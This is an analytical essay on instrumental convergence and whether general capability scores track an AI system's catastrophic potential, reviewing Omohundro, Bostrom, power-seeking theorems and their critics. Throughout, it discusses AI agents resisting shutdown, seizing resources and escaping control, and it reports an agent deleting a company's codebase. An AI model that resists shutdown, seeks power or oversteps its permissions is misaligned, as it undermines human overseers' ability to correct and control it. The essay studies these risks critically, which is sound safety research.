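# Instrumental Convergence and the Claim That General Capability Measures AI Risk

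## The argument, its parts and its terms

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as resources and survival, serve a wide range of final goals. Writers on AI safety have mostly used it to predict what an advanced AI system would try to do. It also bears on how testers should combine a system's results on many tasks into one measure of how much catastrophe it could cause. A tester can weight all tasks equally, or give more weight to those she considers more relevant to danger, such as breaking into a computer network rather than translating a contract. If broad competence is what makes a system dangerous, the extra weighting is unnecessary, because an equally weighted score already reflects the danger.

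General capability is how well a system performs on average over a broad range of tasks. Catastrophic potential is the largest harm a system could cause or enable, regardless of its inclinations. The claim is that general capability tracks catastrophic potential so closely that a test of danger doesn't need to weight tasks differently from a test of general capability.

Some policy and research proposals already use related ideas. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, proposes sorting AI systems into risk tiers by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that risk generally rises with those three properties, and that systems with all three are the hardest to align or control. Both proposals start from broad properties of a system, and neither relies on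 a single score.

### Where the idea comes from

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro gave the thesis its early form. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His recurring example is a chess-playing robot. In a talk in Memphis in March 2008, the transcript of which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he asked how such a machine could do harm. He answered that a robot plays no more chess once it is switched off, so by its own standard of value being switched off is a very bad outcome, and it will act to prevent it. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and to steal resources. The argument is not specific to chess, because space, time, free energy and matter are, he said, useful "for almost all goals". *The Basic AI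 Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a later post on his website, allows exceptions for "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but sets them aside as irrelevant to most real systems.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the name and the standard wording. In the version that Bostrom (2012) gave in *The Superintelligent Will*, the thesis has two halves. One is about usefulness: there are several things that make an agent likelier to reach its final goal once it has them, and this holds across many different goals and circumstances. The other half is a prediction, that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. He lists five:

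- self-preservation
- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals
- cognitive enhancement
- better technology
- resources

He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", and he expects a more intelligent agent to be more likely to notice what would be useful to it.

Bostrom also qualifies the thesis in ways that later summaries tend to omit. Which mental abilities are worth having depends on the agent's goals and situation. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own. An agent without efficient technology for gathering resources may find that gathering them isn't worth the effort, and so may an agent among rivals of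 similar strength.

The instrumental convergence thesis concerns what an agent has reason to pursue, and neither author proposed a way to score danger. Connecting the thesis to a test score, which measures what an agent can do, takes further premises.

### The argument and the counter-claim

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Certain means, such as resources, survival and influence, help with almost any goal.
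2. Skill at obtaining those means consists largely of skills that ordinary tasks also demand, such as planning, prediction and persuasion.
3. A broad score, or one that weights tasks by their simplicity, registers those skills.
4. A system's catastrophic potential depends chiefly on those skills.

The conclusion is that a general score already tracks catastrophic potential, so a tester can do without a separate weighting for dangerous tasks.

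Premise 1 is the half of Bostrom's thesis about usefulness, and later theorems make part of it precise. The argument omits the other half, the prediction that systems will seek power, because a system's potential for harm doesn't depend on whether it would do so. The argument therefore claims less than Bostrom's thesis about what systems will do, but premises 2 to 4 add claims about skills and tests that Omohundro and Bostrom largely don't address.

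Premise 2 looks plausible for some routes to power and doubtful for others. Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues that if others hold the resources, systems will have a motive to get them by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. They will also have a motive to get information by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors. A system that trades well needs much the same abilities as a good commercial assistant, but breaking into a well-defended network takes knowledge that most office work never requires. So one can read the list as support for the view that these routes draw on shared skills or for the view that they need special ones.

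The mention of simplicity in premise 3 refers to theoretical measures that average performance over tasks and give more weight to tasks with shorter descriptions. The best known is universal intelligence, proposed by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who informally define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) points out that nobody can compute their measure in practice, because it requires the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Testers use broad collections of benchmarks instead.

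Premise 4 concerns the largest harm a system could cause, so it can hold even if everyday accidents become rarer as scores rise. Incompetence also causes plenty of harm. Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, observe that very incapable systems are dangerous because they fail at their duties. For example, a better autopilot removes the hazard created by a bad one.

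The counter-claim is that the danger comes from a few specific skills and from what a system's surroundings let it do. A dangerous capability is a specific skill that could contribute directly to large-scale harm, with offensive cyber work as the usual example. An affordance is something the surroundings make possible, such as tools, network access, money, permissions or running time. Someone who holds this view can fully accept premise 1, agreeing that money helps with nearly everything, and still argue that a catastrophe has to happen by some particular route. If every route includes a step that requires a rare skill or a particular permission, the danger depends on whether the system has that skill or permission, and very little on its average performance across hundreds of other tasks.

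Access can matter even when a task requires little skill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recounts that in July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. This was not a catastrophe in the sense used above, but it illustrates the mechanism, since deleting files takes almost no ability but the agent needed permission to do it. Burden and Hernández-Orallo add that control and capability can increase each other. In their account, a system that gains control over its environment also gains new affordances, which may raise its capability, and a more capable system may find weaknesses in its environment that give it more control.

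The two positions part company over a fairly narrow question. Take two systems with the same general score and the same access to the world. On the argument, they should have about the same catastrophic potential. On the counter-claim they could differ enormously, because one of them may have a skill that the other lacks. (The counter-claim adds that one system could differ enormously from itself after someone hands it a set of passwords.)

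### Equal averages, unequal profiles

Suppose two systems take the same four tests. The first scores 70 on every test, and the second scores 100, 100, 60 and 20. Both average 70, so their general capability is the same. Now suppose the fourth test measures offensive cyber skill, and a tester worried about cyberattacks gives it a weight of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each. The first system still scores 70, but the second drops to 40. If the first test had measured the dangerous skill instead and received the 0.7 weight, the second system would have scored 88. An evaluator who has only the plain average cannot tell these cases apart.

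The two profiles differ in generality, which is how evenly competence is spread over tasks, as distinct from its average level. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) draws a similar line between breadth and performance, and treats both as key properties of a general artificial agent. A future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver, for example, would be highly capable at driving and highly autonomous, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* rates its loss-of-control risk as negligible because it can do little else.

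It's tempting to measure generality by how much a system's scores vary, and to call the level profile the more general one. That is right if the four tests are equally hard. If they aren't, it can be backwards. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, build their metric around this point. They plot an agent's success rate $\psi(h)$ against task difficulty $h$, and define capability $\Psi$ as the area under the curve. Spread, $S$, measures how far the curve departs from a clean step, and generality, $\Gamma$, is its reciprocal:

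$$\Psi=\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh \qquad S=\sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh-\Psi^2} \qquad \Gamma=\frac{1}{S}$$

A perfectly general agent solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it. Its spread is zero and its generality infinite. Applied to the four tests, with each test covering one unit of difficulty, the formulas give:

| Scores, easiest test first | Mean | Spread | Generality |
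|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 1.83 | 0.55 |
| 100, 100, 60, 20 | 70 | 0.75 | 1.34 |
| 20, 60, 100, 100 | 70 | 2.48 | 0.40 |

The profile that looked lopsided counts as the most general of the three if its low scores are on the hardest tests, and as the least general if the order of its four scores is reversed. The system with equal scores fails 30 per cent of the time even on easy tests, which suggests that it is missing something at every level of difficulty.

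Capability and generality can vary separately in real data too. Among 496 people who solved perceptual mazes, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.03 between capability and a normalised version of generality. On a test of finding missing letters in a series, two simple programs built around arithmetic progressions reached high capability but were less general than most of the 48 human participants, because they solved difficult series of that one kind and failed on easy series of other kinds. On images of distorted objects, by contrast, the correlation was 0.92, though the experiment's narrow range of difficulty may account for much of that. Finding out how far the average scores of today's AI systems hide this kind of specialisation would require measurement.

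### What it means to track danger

"Track" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

A capability score may rank systems correctly by risk, so that the higher-scoring of any two systems could also do more harm. Arithmetic alone does little to guarantee this. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that if two agents are both perfectly general, the more capable one solves every task the other solves, including dangerous ones. Without perfect generality, a system can score higher than another on average and still be worse at a dangerous task.

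A separate claim is that systems capable of catastrophe score above some threshold and the rest score below it. A regulator could set this threshold in the wrong place even if the score ranks every system perfectly, for instance because developers give their systems better tools each year, so that a score that was once harmless no longer is. The threshold could also be correct even if the score ranks the systems above it in the wrong order.

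A general capability score might rank AI systems by danger even if general capability doesn't cause the danger. Among schoolchildren, shoe size ranks reading ability rather well because both rise with age, although larger feet don't improve reading. Capability and danger could be related in the same way if developers who spend more on training get more of every skill at once. Whether general capability causes the danger matters once someone intervenes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes "machine unlearning", a technique that suppresses particular harmful abilities in a model. If those abilities are the source of the danger, unlearning could make a system much safer while barely changing its general score, which would then mislead anyone who relied on it. If broad competence is the source, unlearning may help little, because a competent enough system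 could work out again what its developers had removed.

The answer may also depend on the kind of harm. Misuse is harm that people cause with the help of an AI system. Loss of control is harm from a system whose operators cannot stop it from pursuing goals they do not want. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a scenario in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". It separates "active" cases, in which systems work to undermine control, from "passive" ones. It also notes that people may have designed or instructed a system to undermine control, so a single event can be both misuse and loss of control.

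In a case of misuse, a person brings the goal, and perhaps the money, laboratory and patience. The system only has to supply what that person lacks, which could be a single narrow skill, and this favours the counter-claim. A system that escapes its operators' control and stays beyond it has to do far more on its own, such as make plans, get resources, deal with people and recover from mistakes. That seems much closer to general capability, and premises 2 and 4 are most likely to be true here. Even then, the risk also depends on propensity, which is how readily a system uses an ability in a given way. The *International AI Safety Report* considers whether a system has control-undermining capabilities separately from whether it would use them, and a score that records only what a system can do doesn't show whether it would.

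## Why power helps with most goals, and what the theorems prove

Premise 1 is that resources, survival and influence help with almost any goal. Omohundro and Bostrom argued for it mostly by example, such as a robot that can't play chess once someone has switched it off. Examples don't establish whether "almost any" means 51 per cent of goals or 99 per cent, or how to count goals. Several researchers have since tried to prove the claim mathematically, which requires a definition of power that doesn't depend on what a particular agent wants.

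### Power as average attainable value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) supplied the definition of power that most later theorems build on. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system is trained by rewarding it for what it does. The model has a finite number of states, and in each one the agent picks an action that takes it to another state, with chance sometimes affecting which one. A reward function $R$ represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so an agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 is very patient. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest discounted total reward the agent can expect when it starts in state $s$.

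Optimal value shows how useful a state is for one goal. To find out how useful it is for goals in general, Turner and colleagues draw reward functions at random from a distribution $\mathcal D$ and take the average:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

The definition of POWER subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The remaining rewards have weights $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$, $\gamma^3$ and so on. The total of these weights, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Multiplying the weighted sum of rewards by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ turns it into a weighted average on the same scale as the rewards. POWER is therefore roughly the reward per step that an optimal agent can expect from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have.

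Suppose an agent stands at a fork. One way leads to shutdown, a final state that it can never leave. The other leads to a junction, where it must choose one of three final outcomes, A, B or C, and then stays there. Each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent collects the same reward forever, and that reward is 1/2 on average, so the POWER of shutdown is 1/2. At the junction it can pick the best of three. The chance that all three rewards fall below $x$ is $x^3$, so the expected best reward, and with it the POWER of the junction, is

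$$\int_0^1 (1-x^3)\,dx=\frac{3}{4}$$

A very patient agent ignores the reward along the way and compares only the four final outcomes. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent does best by going to the junction in 3 cases out of 4 and by shutting itself down in the other. With $n$ outcomes beyond the junction instead of three, the junction's POWER and the share of agents that go there are both $n/(n+1)$. With nine outcomes, for example, one agent in ten would choose shutdown.

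The two figures of 3/4 measure different things, though, and in other environments they can differ. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the action that leads to more POWER is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. The state with more POWER gives access to everything the other state does and more, but going there is a detour for most goals. So a state can be more useful on average even though most agents would do better not to visit it.

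How much a choice affects POWER also depends on whether the agent can undo it. If two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 for an agent with $\gamma=0.99$. A choice can therefore make a large difference to POWER only if it is hard to reverse, as shutdown is.

### The symmetry argument

Independent and uniform rewards make for easy arithmetic, but nobody knows that the goals of real systems look like that. Turner and colleagues get around this with an argument from symmetry, which works for any distribution. Applied to a patient agent at the fork, it goes as follows:

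1. Take any reward function that makes shutdown the best outcome, for example one that gives shutdown 9, A 5, B 3 and C 1.
2. Swap the rewards of shutdown and A. Now A has 9, and the agent does best by going to the junction.
3. The same swap works on every reward function that favours shutdown. It never turns two different functions into the same one, because swapping a second time restores the original.
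4. So for every reward function that favours shutdown there is at least one that favours the junction.

These four rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in six of them, and an outcome beyond the junction gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues call the set of all such rearrangements an orbit. By saying that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean that in every orbit at least as many members favour it as favour the alternative. This sense of "most" is weak because it allows a tie. They also show that if one side has options the other can't match even after relabelling, the reverse statement is false, so in at least some orbits more members favour that side than the other.

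The general theorem replaces the fork with a comparison between sets of possible futures. If the futures open to an agent in one state include a relabelled copy of those open to it in another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions. Under further conditions on what the agent can reach, moving towards the larger set also tends to be optimal. These results hold at any discount rate, but they require an exact symmetry that few environments have.

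A version for agents that care only about their long-run average reward applies much more widely, because it compares only where the agent can end up. It implies that such agents tend not to end up in any given resting state, and shutdown is usually a single resting state. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the video game Pac-Man, in which the player dies by going left and can reach thousands of long-run patterns by going elsewhere. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward therefore doesn't go left, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's normal score.

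Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal agents in finite, fully observable environments, whereas learned behaviour is rarely optimal and agents can't observe everything in most real tasks. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents will accumulate resources at others' expense. They also state that their results don't mathematically prove that superintelligent systems will seek power, and that they don't yet understand formally when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

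The assumption that the agent plays perfectly matters most for a report on capability. Turner and colleagues observe that some course of action would lead a reader to pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They therefore add a second definition of power, which replaces the perfect policy with the best policy the agent knows. They illustrate it with an environment that has five final outcomes and an astronomical number of actions, where two of the outcomes can each be reached by only one action. If each outcome's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random can expect a reward of 1/2. It can expect 3/4 after it has found the three easy outcomes, and 5/6 once it knows the whole environment.

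The agent starts from the same state each time, so the increase comes entirely from skill. Skill also changes which position is better. The first side of this environment has two easy outcomes, and the second has one easy outcome and the two hidden ones. An agent that knows only the easy outcomes can expect 2/3 on the first side and 1/2 on the second, while an agent that knows every outcome can expect 2/3 and 3/4. Unlike universal intelligence, which describes the agent, the main form of POWER describes a position and assumes a perfect agent, so it leaves out the effect of skill.

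### Power without a reward function

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that theorems of this sort assume too much about the agent's surroundings and about its goals, which must take the form of a discounted sum of rewards. He uses a more abstract framework, in which an agent moves through a decision tree to one of a finite set of outcomes. The agent chooses the branch at some points, and chance determines it at others. A strategy fixes every choice in advance and so produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. At any position in the tree, the agent has a set of lotteries to choose from, and Tarsney takes it to have more power when it can bring about a wider range of them.

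He assumes that agents maximise expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. He assumes only that the utilities come from a random distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of preferences, and gives complete indifference zero probability. A ranking of positions is *weakly* convergent if an agent with such random goals is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, the condition must hold for every distribution that meets these assumptions.

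Whether power is convergent then depends on what "a wider range" means:

| A position gives more power than another if its set of lotteries | Convergence |
|---|---|
| contains all of the other's lotteries and more | strict |
| extends beyond the other's lotteries in every direction | absolute |
| contains a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries and more | weak only |
| extends beyond such a copy in every direction | strict |

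The result in the table is weak because offering more lotteries does not always make a path more likely to be chosen, as Tarsney's counterexample shows. It has three outcomes, X, Y and Z. One path gives them fixed chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Both lotteries shift probability from X to Y, so an agent takes the second path if it prefers Y to X and avoids it if it prefers X to Y. With random goals, those two preferences are equally likely.

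The other results cover several items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only the lottery that follows from its doing nothing. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival keeps that option and adds others. Free information can't reduce the set of lotteries available to an agent, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power plausibly expand an agent's options too, although Tarsney calls this connection "a bit more tenuous" because it assumes that generic resources help with literally any end.

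*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that deals with resources directly. The model divides the universe into regions, and the agent moves resources between them to maximise the sum of its utilities for the regions. If the agent is indifferent to a region and can get more out of it than it puts in, it will take resources from there whenever they let it gain elsewhere. If it cares about the region, but the difference between the best and worst states there is worth at most $c$ to it, it will still take the resources when they let it gain more than $c$ elsewhere. Thorstad objects that the model takes the agent's concern for each region as given. The agent's designers would presumably make it care a great deal about the region where people live, and then resources would flow into that region. This is a reason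 not to read the model as a prediction of catastrophe. But premise 1 requires only that the agent benefit from having resources to move, and it does so whether they flow into that region or out of it.

### Why there is no complete ranking

Tarsney proves that no ranking that covers every pair of positions can be even weakly convergent unless we know more about the agent's goals. If power were a single quantity, it would give such a ranking.

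His proof compares two positions. In one, the agent can rule out a single outcome and leave the rest equally likely. In the other, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, an agent that is happy with nine and hates the tenth gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the bad one, but only 11/12 by boosting one it likes. An agent that wants just one of the ten gets 1/9 by ruling out another outcome and 1/4 by boosting its favourite. Neither position is simply more powerful, because agents that are easy to please want protection from the worst outcomes, while agents that are hard to please want a better chance of the few they like.

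POWER has the same problem, because each state's POWER depends on the chosen distribution $\mathcal D$. With independent, uniform utilities, the position that boosts an outcome has an average value of about 0.57 and the position that excludes one has about 0.55, but a different distribution would reverse the order. Turner and colleagues note that in the extreme case of a distribution that rewards only shutdown, shutdown has the highest POWER.

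The incompleteness matters less as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The easy-to-please agent and the hard-to-please agent agree about absolute power because each could use it to get exactly what it wants. Absolute power is probably unattainable, but near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility. Tarsney concludes that convergence will be more useful for predicting what AI agents do when they have a good chance of near-absolute power than when they live in a crowded world like ours, where seeking power is risky and closes off other good options. He makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good without near-absolute power, or for whom seeking it has very serious downsides.

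Premise 1 is therefore most useful for the extreme loss-of-control cases that worry people, and less useful for comparing two middling systems. The prediction also depends indirectly on ability, since only a very capable or very well-placed agent has such a chance.

### From useful to pursued

A thing can be useful without being worth the trouble of getting it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three theses that discussions of AI risk often run together:

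- **Goal Realization**: the half of Bostrom's thesis about usefulness.
- **Goal Pursuit**: the other half, the prediction that many intelligent agents will pursue the useful things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit**: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad writes that money helps with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several values may therefore accept that Goal Realization is true of itself and still decline to act on it. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires much more than an ordinary wish for money, which most people have without wanting to rule the world.

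Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* identifies a similar gap without appealing to morality. Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail. Similarly, an AI agent whose sole goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by first gathering resources and improving its own mind.

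Suppose that, in the fork, going to the junction reduces the agent's reward by 0.25, while shutdown has no penalty. The junction still has a POWER of 3/4, but the share of agents that go there falls from 75 per cent to about 50. With a penalty of 0.5, it falls to about 27 per cent, so most agents choose shutdown even though power is as useful to them as before.

Some people reply that acquiring power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligent system. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is already assuming something about its desires. He is right about drawbacks such as lost time or harm to others. The risk of failure is different, because a more skilful agent is less likely to fail, whatever its desires. So skill can narrow the gap between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, but an agent that objects to the method,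 as Thorstad does to robbery, would still refuse to use it.

Gallow then asks which choices an ideally rational agent would favour if its desires were drawn at random. He uses a lenient test, on which one of $n$ options counts as convergent if the agent has a better than $1/n$ chance of choosing it. He finds that the agent is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and making choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources.

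That contradicts Turner and colleagues less than it seems to. Their theorems prove something close to a bias towards having more choices later, and Gallow accepts that this bias may coincide with a bias towards survival in particular decisions, though he denies that it does in general. He also points out that more options aren't always better, because they take more effort to consider and may provoke resentment and competition. These drawbacks are real, but they arise only in some situations, and the formal results concern the value of the options with such drawbacks set aside.

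Gallow anticipates that reply and considers it empty. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends with no downside, power is valuable by definition, and so are birthday candles with no downside. Tarsney responds that his results are elementary but not tautological. He measures power by the range of lotteries available, independently of any particular agent's ends. His results also show that if one position's range extends beyond another's in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent to everything will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. That seems a fair answer to the charge of triviality, although the risk an agent would accept may be far smaller than the risks of seeking power in practice.

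Other philosophers dispute parts of the thesis that even Gallow accepts. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which would remove one of Gallow's three biases. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the whole case needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and expresses doubt that existing accounts can support a dangerous form of convergence. Tarsney's framework offers one such account, in which something promotes a goal if it raises the expected utility the agent can attain. This account covers only agents that maximise expected utility, and Tarsney is sceptical of the argument that every highly optimised agent must do so.

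### Objections to the theorems

Thorstad argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. His first objection is that they concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent could do both without taking anything from anyone. It might even have fewer options after disempowering humanity, since there would be fewer people to deal with. Turner and colleagues could concede most of this, because they labelled the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources a conjecture. Tarsney gives an example of power that takes nothing from others. If friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that they accept any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. He adds that power becomes at least partly competitive once agents want different things and won't give way.

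A more technical objection concerns the theorems' reliance on counting states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move through but never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. At the fork described above, suppose Dreamland has 97 states, and the agent can settle in any of them. With independent rewards, the best outcome lies in Dreamland in 97 cases out of 100, so most agents should go there and do no harm. If that is right, designers have an easy fix. If it is wrong, because a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then counting states is a bad way to predict behaviour, which also undermines the prediction that agents avoid shutdown.

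A defender can reply that the count should include only differences that matter to the agent. If an agent values all the dreams equally, Dreamland is best in one case out of four, as shutdown was. An agent whose goal concerns the outside world, such as curing a disease, would value the dreams equally because none of them cures anyone, and it has more to gain elsewhere. I think this is the better way to read the theorem, but it requires the defender to say what kinds of goals AI systems will have. Much of the theorem's appeal was that it seemed to make this unnecessary.

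Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange these values, 18 favour a crime, the same count as at the fork. That doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because nothing in his upbringing or psychology made the other arrangements real possibilities. Likewise, the values of a system that has learned from reasonable training data aren't drawn at random from an orbit.

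Turner and colleagues partly agree. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. In a follow-up paper, which Thorstad quotes, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, so most settings would produce agents that seek power. Thorstad answers that this goes well beyond the theorems and needs its own argument. He also objects that the models describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. Tarsney's framework avoids part of this objection, since its agents can have any preferences over outcomes, including moral ones. But he doesn't claim that the goals of real systems will be close to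 random.

An informal argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit starts from the ways training goes wrong. In one experiment that Thorstad recounts, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. He accepts that such errors will continue, but he sees no example close to the degree of misalignment a catastrophe would require. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model can recognise the moral problem, but weaker evidence of how an agent with tools and a long task would act, which behavioural tests measure more directly.

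An agent that wants power may want only a limited amount. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power without necessarily obliterating their competitors, partly because they may care at least modestly about people elsewhere. Tarsney's result on near-absolute power gives a reason to expect less restraint, since an agent that could use such power to get nearly everything it wants has a strong reason to take it. He says a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But the theorems don't establish that probability for real systems, because it depends on their goals and on the costs and risks they face.

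### What premise 1 may claim

Premise 1 is defensible as a version of Goal Realization. More options, information and resources help agents with most goals, if the agents can use them and don't have to give up too much to get them. One exception is an agent that wants to be shut down, and not all positions can be ranked on a single scale of power. Nobody has proved that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, but the argument about test scores doesn't depend on that.

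The theorems also do not address how an agent gets from a weak position to a strong one. At the fork, the agent only has to choose the right path, but outside such models it also needs the skills to reach the strong position, which are the subject of premise 2.

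## From shared means to shared skills

Premise 2 is that the skills needed to obtain resources, survival and influence are largely skills that ordinary tasks also demand. People who argue from instrumental convergence to danger often leave it unstated, perhaps because it sounds like premise 1, which is about what an agent has reason to want rather than what it can do. Money is useful to a violinist, a chemist and a burglar, for example, but playing the violin well doesn't make anyone good at burglary.

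### The common-subtasks argument

The best defence of premise 2 comes from a short post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. Its pseudonymous author, tailcalled (2022), in *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, reasons as follows:

1. No algorithm does best on all conceivable tasks.
2. Real tasks share subtasks, so some algorithms are useful for many of them.
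3. Skill at the shared subtasks is what general intelligence consists of.
4. Gaining and keeping power is one of the shared subtasks.
5. So almost any highly capable system will be good at gaining power.

Step 1 comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that all algorithms do equally well when averaged over every conceivable task. Suppose one arithmetic test awards a point for each right answer, and another deducts a point for each right answer. A program that gets every sum right averages zero over the two tests, and so does a program that gets every sum wrong.

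A small example shows how step 2 breaks the tie. Suppose a program sees two binary digits and has to guess a third. There are eight possible strings of three digits, and either digit can follow each opening pair, so every guessing rule is right for four strings and wrong for four. But if only 000, 010, 101 and 111 occur, the rule "repeat the first digit" is always right and the opposite rule is always wrong. According to tailcalled, the real world is like the second case. People need correct arithmetic far more often than incorrect arithmetic, and a program that can classify images in general is useful in a way that a program for classifying one particular image isn't.

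This doesn't require intelligence to have a simple core. As tailcalled points out, acquiring resources takes a lot of supporting thought. AI researchers make progress by finding methods for subproblems that keep coming up. Some image-recognition networks work well because light behaves in regular ways, and training on internet text works because the text reflects much of the rest of the world. General intelligence might be a large collection of such methods.

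A forum user called leogao concluded in the comments that advanced AI is dangerous for the same reason that it is useful. On this view, the behaviour people want and the behaviour they fear come from the same kind of thinking, so there is no single faulty part to remove. That would make machine unlearning less promising. Leogao suggests that less general systems might turn out to be surprisingly effective, which could offer a way out, but wouldn't count on this.

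Erik Jenner, another commenter, mostly agreed but objected that a task requires only a limited amount of power. An AI system that designs nanotechnology may need laboratories and computers. Disabling every human who might interfere would further raise its chance of success, but nobody wants it to do that. In reply, tailcalled suggested that a system could build powerful infrastructure without using it against people. Both points concern propensity rather than catastrophic potential.

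### Two meanings of "subtask"

The argument uses "subtask" in two senses. It can mean a goal that many plans share, such as having money, or a piece of work that takes one skill, such as adding numbers. Step 4 is plausible for shared goals, but step 3 is about skills. People add numbers in much the same way whatever the numbers are for, but they get money by working, trading, begging or committing fraud, which require different knowledge. "Being good at getting power" therefore describes a set of skills, and an agent can have some of them without the others.

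Many tasks also come with the resources they require. Someone who asks an AI system to translate a contract supplies the contract, the computer and the electricity. The system can become an excellent translator without practice at obtaining them.

A defender can answer that obtaining something involves several smaller skills, such as finding out who has it, predicting what those people will do and planning how to approach them. Ordinary tasks do require these skills. This answer supports a weaker version of step 5, in which general ability provides part of what is needed to gain power.

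Logan Zoellner, a third commenter, thought the argument gave the wrong explanation of general intelligence. In his view, general intelligence is possible because the world is orderly, so an algorithm that favours simple hypotheses will do well. He had in mind AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives simpler ones more weight. His example was a program that must both play Go and factor large integers on an idealised computer with no resources to acquire. Instrumental convergence is irrelevant there, but a preference for simplicity would still help.

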